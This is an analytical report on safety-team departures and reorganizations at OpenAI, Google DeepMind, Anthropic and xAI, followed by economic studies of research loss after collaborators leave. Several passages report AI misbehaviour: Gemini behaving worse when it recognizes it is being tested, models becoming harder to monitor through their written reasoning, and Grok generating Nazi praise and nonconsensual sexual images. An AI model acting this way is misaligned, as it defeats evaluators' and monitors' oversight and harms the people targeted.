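OpenAI kept publishing serious safety research, much of it about faults its engineers could already observe in current models, but it largely gave up its longer-term program on training systems that no human can check. The departures probably contributed, since the people who cared most about that program now worked for a competitor. But the science had also changed. Models that write out long chains of reasoning barely existed in 2023, and a safety researcher who had stayed might well have chosen to study them. The field may even have gained, because two labs now worked on related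 problems.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could cope with the systems it was building. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team as he left. The team's economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. According to Fortune, Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going, though he wrote in his farewell essay that he was passing some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment.

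The economic research was the easiest part to reassign, because Chatterji's job already covered it. Telling the company that it isn't ready fits less naturally into another department's work. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned a few weeks later. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* described her exit as part of a wave of resignations by employees who often blamed a changing culture and too little investment in safety.

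Altman had created Mission Alignment in September 2024, on the day Murati announced she was leaving. It was meant to keep the company's work in line with its stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. He chose Joshua Achiam to lead it. Achiam, a safety researcher, had joined as an intern in 2017 and was known for speaking up. In 2018 he asked Elon Musk, then a director of OpenAI, whether building AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey inscribed with a message urging him never to stop being a jackass for the sake of safety, according to Leiphone's *OpenAI权力洗牌* (2026).

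OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company said the team's members were still doing similar work elsewhere. Yicai's *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (2026) called the new title empty and said it took Achiam away from reviewing products before launch. He left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years, saying he had no specific reason and could now pursue the same mission outside a leading lab.

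In this case the departure came five months after the closure, so it can't have caused it. If Mission Alignment's work suffered, it was because OpenAI reorganized the team. It is hard to tell how much the work suffered, because the team had produced little that outsiders could compare with what came afterwards.

Part of its subject also moved to a new "strategic futures" team, which proposes policy to governments and works on rules for the lab itself. The team's leader, Dean Ball, is a former White House adviser who had helped write the American government's AI plan. He joined OpenAI in the week Achiam announced his exit. Two months later Ball was warning publicly that losing control of AI was "entirely possible" without action, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. It therefore seems too simple to say, as commentators in China and America did, that a lobbyist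 was replacing an idealist. But a team that also has to win over governments may find it awkward to tell them that its own employer is unprepared.

### Preparedness and Safety Systems

Preparedness changed leaders more often than any of the other teams. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, moved him to other research nine months later, and later also moved his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of Preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI closed the team at the end of July.

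OpenAI denies the closure. It told Constantin that Saachi Jain, its head of safety, oversees the research leaders for each kind of risk. The timing was awkward either way, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same month.

OpenAI continued to assess its models after splitting up Preparedness. Within about two months, it had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and had shelved a launch after failed safety tests. Both findings caused delays or lost the company money, so the split did not prevent unwelcome results, if that was its purpose.

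Safety Systems, the larger department, tests models, builds safeguards and advises on launches. Lilian Weng built it up after the release of GPT-4 and led it until she left in November 2024. Her replacement, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, and the department continued under him for almost two years.

When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and made Jain the interim head of Safety Systems. According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that Zeff obtained for Wired. He wrote that safety was harder to coordinate than ever because models were training "at a much faster cadence" and releases were closer together. He also said the merger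 would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.

That may be true, since researchers who sit with the people training a model can find faults while there is still time to fix them. The risk is that their manager now also answers for research progress, and has to choose between safety and progress when a safety test delays a model. Gizmodo offered the charitable reading that an immature industry is still working out where safety checks belong, and noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

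Still, the company lost a lot of experience in a few weeks. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left in July too. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed these exits with those of the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, and quoted one source who said the wider shake-up was an overdue removal of weak leaders. It also cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganization.

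Health played a part in at least one of the executive exits. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, took medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of a chronic illness that affects heart rate and blood pressure. She told staff that throughout her time at OpenAI she had "postponed medical tests and new therapies" to focus on her job, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). She stepped down in July and stayed on as an adviser. Brockman, who had been covering for her, took over her product teams and the company's sales strategy. Her case is better evidence of strain at the top of OpenAI than the public resignation letters, though her illness began long before she worked there.

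Weng also cited her health when she left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded with Murati, in the summer of 2026. She said she was looking for a more focused job. If she has gone back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, as Axios relayed, she presumably expected a research post at a big lab to be easier on her than running a small one.

That same summer, OpenAI was looking for a permanent head of Safety Systems, Weng's former job. Her reported return would bring back the person who knew the department's early years best, but to work on one of the technologies that safety researchers fear most. OpenAI would then have attracted an experienced safety leader but given her other work. The choice may have been entirely hers, and she may apply what she knows about safety in the new role.

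### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had hired them after the exits of 2024. Before joining, they had started a position paper involving several labs on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, the approach Baker's team had tested. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor this way, and Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for misaligned behavior and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.

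Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed mishandled sensitive information. According to QbitAI's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026), the Journal reported that an internal investigation found they had shared such information, including details of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations, but gave no specifics. In a 9 October statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News.

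The researchers give a different account, and each describes a separate reason for the firings. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

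Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in their joint letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang writes that she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni writes that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. All three deny leaking the story, published by The Information in September, that a new OpenAI technique made models harder to monitor. They point out that the leak damaged their own negotiations with other labs.

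The two sides agree that Wang opened the email, Balesni shared edited material with outsiders, and Korbak talked closely with METR. They disagree about whether this was allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation during the investigation itself. The written rules that applied in August would do much to settle this. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct or changed its standards afterwards.

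OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the company had dismissed him over a document on future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. Two such disputes in under three years suggest that OpenAI had still not made clear enough what staff could share outside the company. They don't prove retaliation, because safety staff at any lab deal with outsiders more than most of their colleagues do and so have more chances to break a confidentiality rule.

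The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff matters more for safety work than OpenAI's motive. Even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, its other researchers could become afraid to contact METR. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside organizations, and warned that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to cut METR's access.

OpenAI continued to work with outside assessors after the dismissals. In mid-November it announced agreements with four, including METR, to work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A study of written reasoning by Wang and colleagues came out the same month, which suggests that research on that subject continued too, though the study, like the papers of summer 2024, may report work that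 began before the dismissals. Balesni's negotiations with other labs would be harder for someone else to take over, because they depended on personal trust.

David Robinson, who wrote safety reports, also resigned in the same weeks. He had been trying to hire OpenAI's first "safety transparency editor" to manage the reports from start to finish. QbitAI found that on 3 October the job was still open and no one had been named to replace Robinson.

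### Departures or decisions

Most of the damage at OpenAI seems to have come from decisions about priorities and resources, which also led to many of the departures. The order of events supports this, because in most cases the company had cut, moved or closed something before the leader left.

| Team | What happened first | What continued, and under whom | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early alignment researchers, 2020–21 | Leaders left | Human feedback, under Leike | Most interpretability, for about two years |
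| Superalignment, 2024 | A shortage of computing power | Related research in other teams, at first under Schulman | The four-year program |
| AGI Readiness, 2024 | Leader decided to leave | Economic research, under Chatterji | A separate team to judge the company's readiness |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Company closed the team | Similar work in other teams | A team with that task alone |
| Preparedness, 2024–26 | Company moved two leaders, then split up the work | Tests for dangerous abilities, under Jain | One team covering all catastrophic risks, by the Financial Times' account |

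In both of the first two rows, OpenAI lost people who were among the best in their field, but it wanted the first group's work much more than the second's. After the inventors of training from human feedback left in 2021, the company hired a replacement and had a working product within two years. After the leaders of Superalignment left in 2024, it closed the team within days.

One could argue that the team lacked computing power because Sutskever had lost influence. Leike said his team struggled in the months before he resigned, and by then Sutskever had lost his board seat and much of his influence. If Sutskever had kept both, the team might have received its computers. This is a good argument, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out. If it is right, the harm came from a loss of authority that would not appear in a count of resignations, since Sutskever was still an employee at the time.

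The departures themselves also did some harm. OpenAI quickly filled most of its vacant safety posts, often with people who already knew the work. But its promise of a fifth of its computing power seems to have lapsed after May 2024, and a new head of alignment has less reason to insist on a promise the company made to someone else. OpenAI also lost the people most interested in controlling systems beyond human understanding, and it did not rebuild that program under anyone else.

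Chen's memo said that models were arriving faster than safety staff could coordinate their work on them. More staff or a slower schedule might have fixed this, but better retention would not have. OpenAI chose to reorganize, although it also paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in. Even then, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

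This judgment rests on what OpenAI published and what former staff told reporters, and neither includes a budget. If OpenAI disclosed how much computing power its safety researchers receive each year, outsiders could check whether cuts came before or after the departures. The best-known figure it has announced is from July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later.

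## Changes of leadership at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

At OpenAI, departures and reorganizations happened so close together that it is hard to tell how each affected safety work. Three other labs offer some contrast. In 2026 Google DeepMind lost several of its best-known researchers and changed its leader, Anthropic apparently kept all its founders, and xAI lost every founder except Elon Musk. Low turnover was not enough to protect Anthropic's safety commitments. The company dropped its best-known one that February, while DeepMind's safety team kept publishing under the same leaders.

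### Who left DeepMind

In June 2026 Google lost two prominent researchers within a day. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

On 5 August, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) wrote that this formalized his move away from daily management. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. News came the same day that Jeff Dean, Google's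 chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with three colleagues. Alphabet invested in the new company, so the parting was probably friendly.

None of these people was known mainly for safety work, and the reasons current and former staff gave Nolan had little to do with safety. The staff mentioned rivals' cash offers, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products.

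### DeepMind's safety team

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, DeepMind's main group working on existential risks from AI. He and his colleague Seb Farquhar also helped write the team's previous public summary in August 2024, so the same people have spoken for it for about two years. In July 2026, after the June exits, the team was recruiting in all its research areas.

Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team had "significant leadership support". A job advertisement is unlikely to include complaints, but they did admit that the team's focus on future systems had probably made it late to some useful work on current ones. They don't say how many people have left the team, but replacing anyone would be slow because hiring usually takes at least a couple of months.

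The team published a good deal in those two years. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that many researchers had thought a model's written reasoning was useless for monitoring because it often didn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The team argued that this mismatch occurred mostly on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks a model has to use the text as working memory, so the text must contain some of the real reasoning. The team tested this argument in experiments, then developed a measure of how many steps in a row a model can reason without writing anything down. Cumulative work like this is easier when the people who began it are still there.

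Research programs can also wind down while their leaders stay. Google DeepMind's interpretability group, led by Neel Nanda, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. The results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing, so the group moved most of its effort elsewhere. If Nanda had resigned around the same time, outsiders might well have blamed his departure for the change.

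DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, grew in the same period. The second version set out more clearly what protections DeepMind expects at each level of dangerous ability, and added a section on misalignment, the first in any company's framework. The third added harmful manipulation to the risks covered. Shah's team did much of the work on the first version, but staff across Google now share the work. The team also tries to turn difficult concepts into approximate measurements, so that colleagues can make decisions that used to require an expert. Both changes should make the work less vulnerable to any one resignation.

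Like the rest of DeepMind, the safety team now works more closely on Gemini. It used to avoid the product's immediate safety problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor proxies for future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them may carry over. That is a good scientific reason, but it also suits a company focused on Gemini, and it is hard to separate the scientific motive from the commercial one. The team still studies how to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors, a kind of research that OpenAI largely gave up.

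### Advice without a veto

80,000 Hours released the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* in June 2026 but recorded it before Anthropic's February policy change. In it, Shah explained how his team can object to a launch. He takes the problem to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she escalates it and recommends not releasing the model, but Pichai can overrule them both.

Dragan used to be head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Shah sees her position as a source of influence. The position also makes her responsible for a product that a safety warning could delay. OpenAI created the same conflict when it merged safety with research.

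Shah dislikes the idea of a veto because it treats the safety team and the company as adversaries. He thinks outsiders should instead picture the company as apathetic, though he believes it does care. A model like Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can make it worse at something unrelated, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

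If he is right, the safety team depends heavily on engineers who know what a given change will break. Its probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, were complicated to install because they affected many parts of Google's systems. Losing experienced Gemini engineers could slow such projects even if nobody left the safety team. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a count of safety staff would not reveal it.

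Hassabis's move could matter more. Shah said that DeepMind's founding mission was one reason it had long paid for a safety team it didn't strictly need. Hassabis told staff in August that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, but he no longer runs the lab day to day. The safety team's summary and job advertisement both date from July, so they don't show how the team has fared under Kavukcuoglu.

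DeepMind reduces one source of deadline pressure by not requiring every test for dangerous abilities before every launch. Shah argues that such a requirement encourages staff to design quick tests instead of good ones. DeepMind sets its warning thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, so that a test of the previous model, or one from a month earlier, can cover a new release. This relies on abilities improving gradually. Shah accepts that a model's tendency to misbehave can change suddenly between versions, and that staff have to test for that before release if their safety argument depends on it.

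### What DeepMind allows its researchers to publish

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of research and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. According to Nolan, the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its work. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

Some papers about weaknesses in DeepMind's models have still come out. One paper on the July list, *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized a test, because it treated the test as one of strategic skill. Another examines why simple filters on training data failed to improve a model's safety.

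Nobody outside DeepMind can count the papers it delayed or blocked. Shah and Farquhar say they haven't published their recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a weaker judge, or most of their work on safeguards. They don't blame the review process, and the work could equally well be unpublished because it is unfinished or for security reasons. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to keep publishing papers "where we can".

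The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the safety report accompanying Gemini 3 Pro gave no scores for a second cybersecurity test, although DeepMind had relied on that test to conclude that the model was below a critical level of ability. Shah replied that the test was reliable enough for that decision but still changing, so later scores would not have been comparable. He sees the report as a formal record that the company judged the model safe, and thinks details belong in papers. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that this could look convenient to a cynic.

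Shah's distinction is useful to researchers who want to build on a test, but a detailed paper may appear long after the launch, when it is too late to object. He would rather let outside auditors examine the tests themselves. Until they can, a lab might publish every report on time and still leave out the result that determined the decision.

### Anthropic's founders and its promise to pause

Anthropic's founding team was reportedly intact in early 2026, and the people whose departures made news afterwards had joined later. Jacob Coxon left after about four months. Tom Blomfield, who arrived in July to work on computing capacity, left in November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, and Jan Leike joined from OpenAI in 2024, but Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned in February.

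Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original text, under which the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training.

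Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

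Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

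The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "nonbinding", and regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some circumstances. The previous version was in force for more than nine months, but Anthropic has since revised the new one three times in 91 days. It publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

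Departures don't explain Anthropic's decision to drop its safety pledge. Sharma left about two weeks earlier, but he didn't name a particular decision he opposed, and none of Anthropic's reasons concerned its staff. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and a co-founder, defended the change to Time magazine. OpenAI's promise of computing power seems to have lapsed after the leaders who had received it left, whereas Anthropic's leadership had stayed in place when it withdrew its own promise.

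How hard a commitment is to keep seems to be a better predictor of its survival than turnover. In May 2025 the same leadership activated the safeguards for the third level, including classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it could do this at reasonable cost, and that the policy led it to develop better classifiers. But it dropped the part of the policy that might have forced it to stop building models. Stable staff may still have helped it to keep its commitment to the safeguards.

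Critics considered the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a betrayal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any lab worthless. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to change with the technology.

Shah had defended that kind of flexibility before the change. He recalled that a few years ago many people wanted to add more alignment research to models' training data, but most experts would now rather filter it out. A company that had committed to including it would be bound by a bad rule. He also thought companies could always escape a promise made in a blog post. He noted that Anthropic had already softened its wording in earlier revisions, and he trusts Google's statements more because Google promises less.

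Wiblin suggested that Shah's view could be summed up as "personnel is policy". Shah mostly agreed, but added that the wise and well-motivated people could be outside auditors. Anthropic's case supports his view that written promises are weak, but it is less reassuring about relying on a lab's own staff, because the public cannot check whether they changed the promise because they had learned something or because keeping it had become burdensome.

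### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's central argument was that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as it wrote in a statement quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

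The argument depends on how rivals respond and on how dangerous the pausing lab would have been. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year and two rivals have a 3% chance each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful lab pauses, its 1% disappears. The world becomes less safe only if each rival's risk then rises above 3.5%, which is quite possible, since customers and investors might move to the rivals and lead them to speed up.

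But the original commitment applied when Anthropic could *not* make its own models adequately safe. Its risk might then be 3%, the same as each rival's, and the total about 9%. A pause would do harm only if it raised each rival's risk from 3% to more than 4.5%. The case against pausing alone is therefore weakest in the situation the commitment was written for. A defender could reply that a leading safety-minded lab also makes its rivals safer, through its research and its influence on governments, and that a pause would reduce its ability to do so. The two sides mainly disagree about how large that reduction would be.

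### xAI

xAI had 12 founders, including Musk, and six had gone by 11 February 2026. By 28 March all 11 of the others had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, listed Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as the person in charge in May.

One of those founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). xAI is the hardest of the three labs to judge because it is unclear who took over his safety duties, how many people did safety work under him, or how many do now.

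Four of Musk's 11 xAI co-founders left before SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. The other seven left within eight weeks of the merger, so it probably caused at least some of those exits. Musk said that reorganizing for speed had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", but eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted that he didn't specify who had resigned and who had been pushed out.

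None of the first six founders to leave expressed hostility, and Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team. No founder's exit has been publicly tied to a dispute over safety. Their politeness is weak evidence that there was no dispute, because SpaceX was preparing to go public and any founder who still held a stake had a financial reason to be tactful.

xAI's best-known safety failures came before most of the exits. In the summer of 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Late that year users flooded X with sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, allegedly including children. Ba and eight other founders, counting Musk, were still at the company. The later departures can't have caused these failures, and keeping most of the founders had not prevented them.

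The exits could still affect xAI because Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, was among the last to leave and presumably knew a great deal about how Grok's models came to behave as they do. But in a post quoted by Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. If the new systems differ enough from the old ones, that knowledge will be less useful, and the company will need people who can design new safety tests.

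### How far three labs can settle the question

| Lab | Leadership in 2026 | Who leads safety work | Safety publications | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis gave up daily control, and senior researchers left | Shah, who reports to Dragan | Continued until at least July 2026 | Framework expanded, with few firm promises |
| Anthropic | Founders apparently all still there | Several people, including Hubinger for alignment science | Regular Risk Reports introduced | Promise to pause alone dropped |
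| xAI | Every founder except Musk left | Unclear since Ba's exit | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic dropped its promise even though its staff was stable, so stable staff don't guarantee stable commitments. But three companies are too few to show how much stability helps on average. Anthropic might have dropped its promise sooner if turnover had been higher, or kept it longer if its founders had been less confident in their own judgment.

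The labs also differ in many other ways that could affect both who leaves and what happens to safety work, which makes them hard to compare. DeepMind belongs to a large, profitable company, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and xAI had just merged with a rocket maker. New laws complicate the comparison further. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from developers of the most capable models, so a lab may now keep publishing them because the law requires it, regardless of who works there.

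DeepMind's record is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a lab lost its safety researchers. The people who left in the summer of 2026 were mostly famous scientists and Gemini engineers, while Shah, Farquhar and Nanda stayed.

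## Studies of what happens to research when colleagues leave

The labs' own histories don't show how much research was lost with each departure, because no one can observe what would have happened if, for example, OpenAI's safety leaders had stayed in 2024. Economists have measured this effect in other fields by studying researchers whose colleagues died suddenly or were politically persecuted. Most of these studies count papers and patents. There is less evidence about safety, and the most detailed case is the loss of a space shuttle.

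### Why deaths make good evidence

A sudden death is a natural experiment because, unlike most resignations, it has nothing to do with how the research was going. A purge can also be one if the government picks its victims for reasons unrelated to their work.

Economists still need to estimate what would have happened if the person had lived, so they pair each bereaved researcher with a similar one whose collaborator survived and compare how the two groups' output changes. If the bereaved group goes from ten papers a year to nine while the other group goes from ten to eleven, the estimated loss is two papers a year rather than one, because the bereaved group would presumably have risen to eleven too. This method only works if both groups' output was following the same trend before the deaths, which economists can check in the earlier data.

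### Coauthors of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. These scientists belonged to an elite of roughly 5% of the profession, selected using measures such as citations, grants and prizes. The researchers followed 5,267 medical-school faculty who had written papers with one of the scientists who died, and matched nearly all of them with coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive.

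After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The 5% figure excludes papers written with the star, which the 8% figure includes, so the coauthors also produced less work without the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. Grief would have reduced output at once and then faded, so they thought it more likely that coauthors were gradually using up the star's last ideas, or felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant. When they assigned made-up death dates to the comparison group, they found no such decline, as expected if the deaths caused it.

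Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so an 8% loss across the group is about the same as nearly four of them stopping work. Most had not worked closely with the star. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last one nine years before the death.

The economists also tried to find out what the star had been providing. Similarity of subject mattered much more than closeness of collaboration or access to grant money. The estimates imply that the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the rest. The closest and most recent partners lost only slightly more than other coauthors, and the difference could be due to chance. They should have lost the most if the star had been providing a particular skill within a team. Coauthors of stars who sat on grant panels didn't lose more than others,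 though they should have if the star had been providing access to money. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They called their case circumstantial because they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as some stars having influence with journal editors. They also expected the deaths of ordinary scientists to have much smaller effects.

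### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors as well as stars. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, then matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who had died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches.

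Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The records didn't give the cause of death, so some co-inventors may have had time to prepare, but the results held when the economists excluded people who had ever claimed large medical expenses.

Most of the loss came from inventions the pair would have made together. In the years after the death, survivors produced on average about 9% fewer patents, but only about 3% fewer excluding patents shared with the dead partner. The effect was larger for pairs who had worked together a lot. It also depended on seniority. Survivors lost more when their partner had earned at least as much as they did, and losing a lower-paid partner had no clear effect.

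A good partner could be hard to replace because such people are hard to find, or because two people need years to learn to work well together. Jaravel and colleagues tested the first explanation by looking at inventors whose workplaces had many others in the same specialty. These inventors found new partners sooner, but their output suffered just as much. Four more years between a pair's first joint patent application and one partner's death roughly doubled the loss. Such pairs build up what the economists call "team-specific capital", a kind of tacit knowledge that two people hold jointly, so a company can't get it back by hiring someone equally talented.

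### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the German government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome people from public jobs, including university posts. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚 2012), a review of research on the purge, reports that between 13% and 18% of the country's university researchers lost their positions within two years. Some departments lost more than half their scientists, while others at the same university lost none. The dismissed researchers had better records than average and included several Nobel laureates.

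*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that those who kept their jobs became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones.

Jaravel and colleagues cite a related finding by Waldinger that losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's publications, by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. An earlier version of the research, *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the quality of the local faculty did matter a great deal to doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network outside their university.

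Despite the finding about department colleagues, the dismissals hurt the universities, which lost everything the dismissed scientists would have produced. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* describes a later paper in which Waldinger compared the dismissals with Allied bombing of university buildings. He found that losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals lasted for decades.

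### Why collaborators suffer and neighbors don't

| Relation to the person lost | American life scientists | American inventors | German scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator | 5% to 8% less output, with no recovery | 15% less after eight years | 13% to 16.5% less |
| Colleague in the same workplace who was not a collaborator | Not measured | No loss, and slightly more patents | No loss |

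The results are more consistent than they first seem. Researchers depend on their collaborators, and people who work near each other don't necessarily collaborate. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that inventors may even benefit when someone else at their firm dies, by getting a promotion or resources that would have gone to that person.

The studies really disagree only about the closeness of the partnership, which mattered a lot among inventors but hardly at all among the coauthors of stars. The most likely reason is that the inventors lost ordinary colleagues, who are mainly valuable to people who work with them regularly, whereas a star may have ideas good enough to help someone who meets them once a year.

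For a safety team, an organization chart is therefore a poor guide to the damage a resignation will do. A researcher on another team who wrote most of their papers with the person leaving may be affected more than someone at the next desk.

### When outsiders move in

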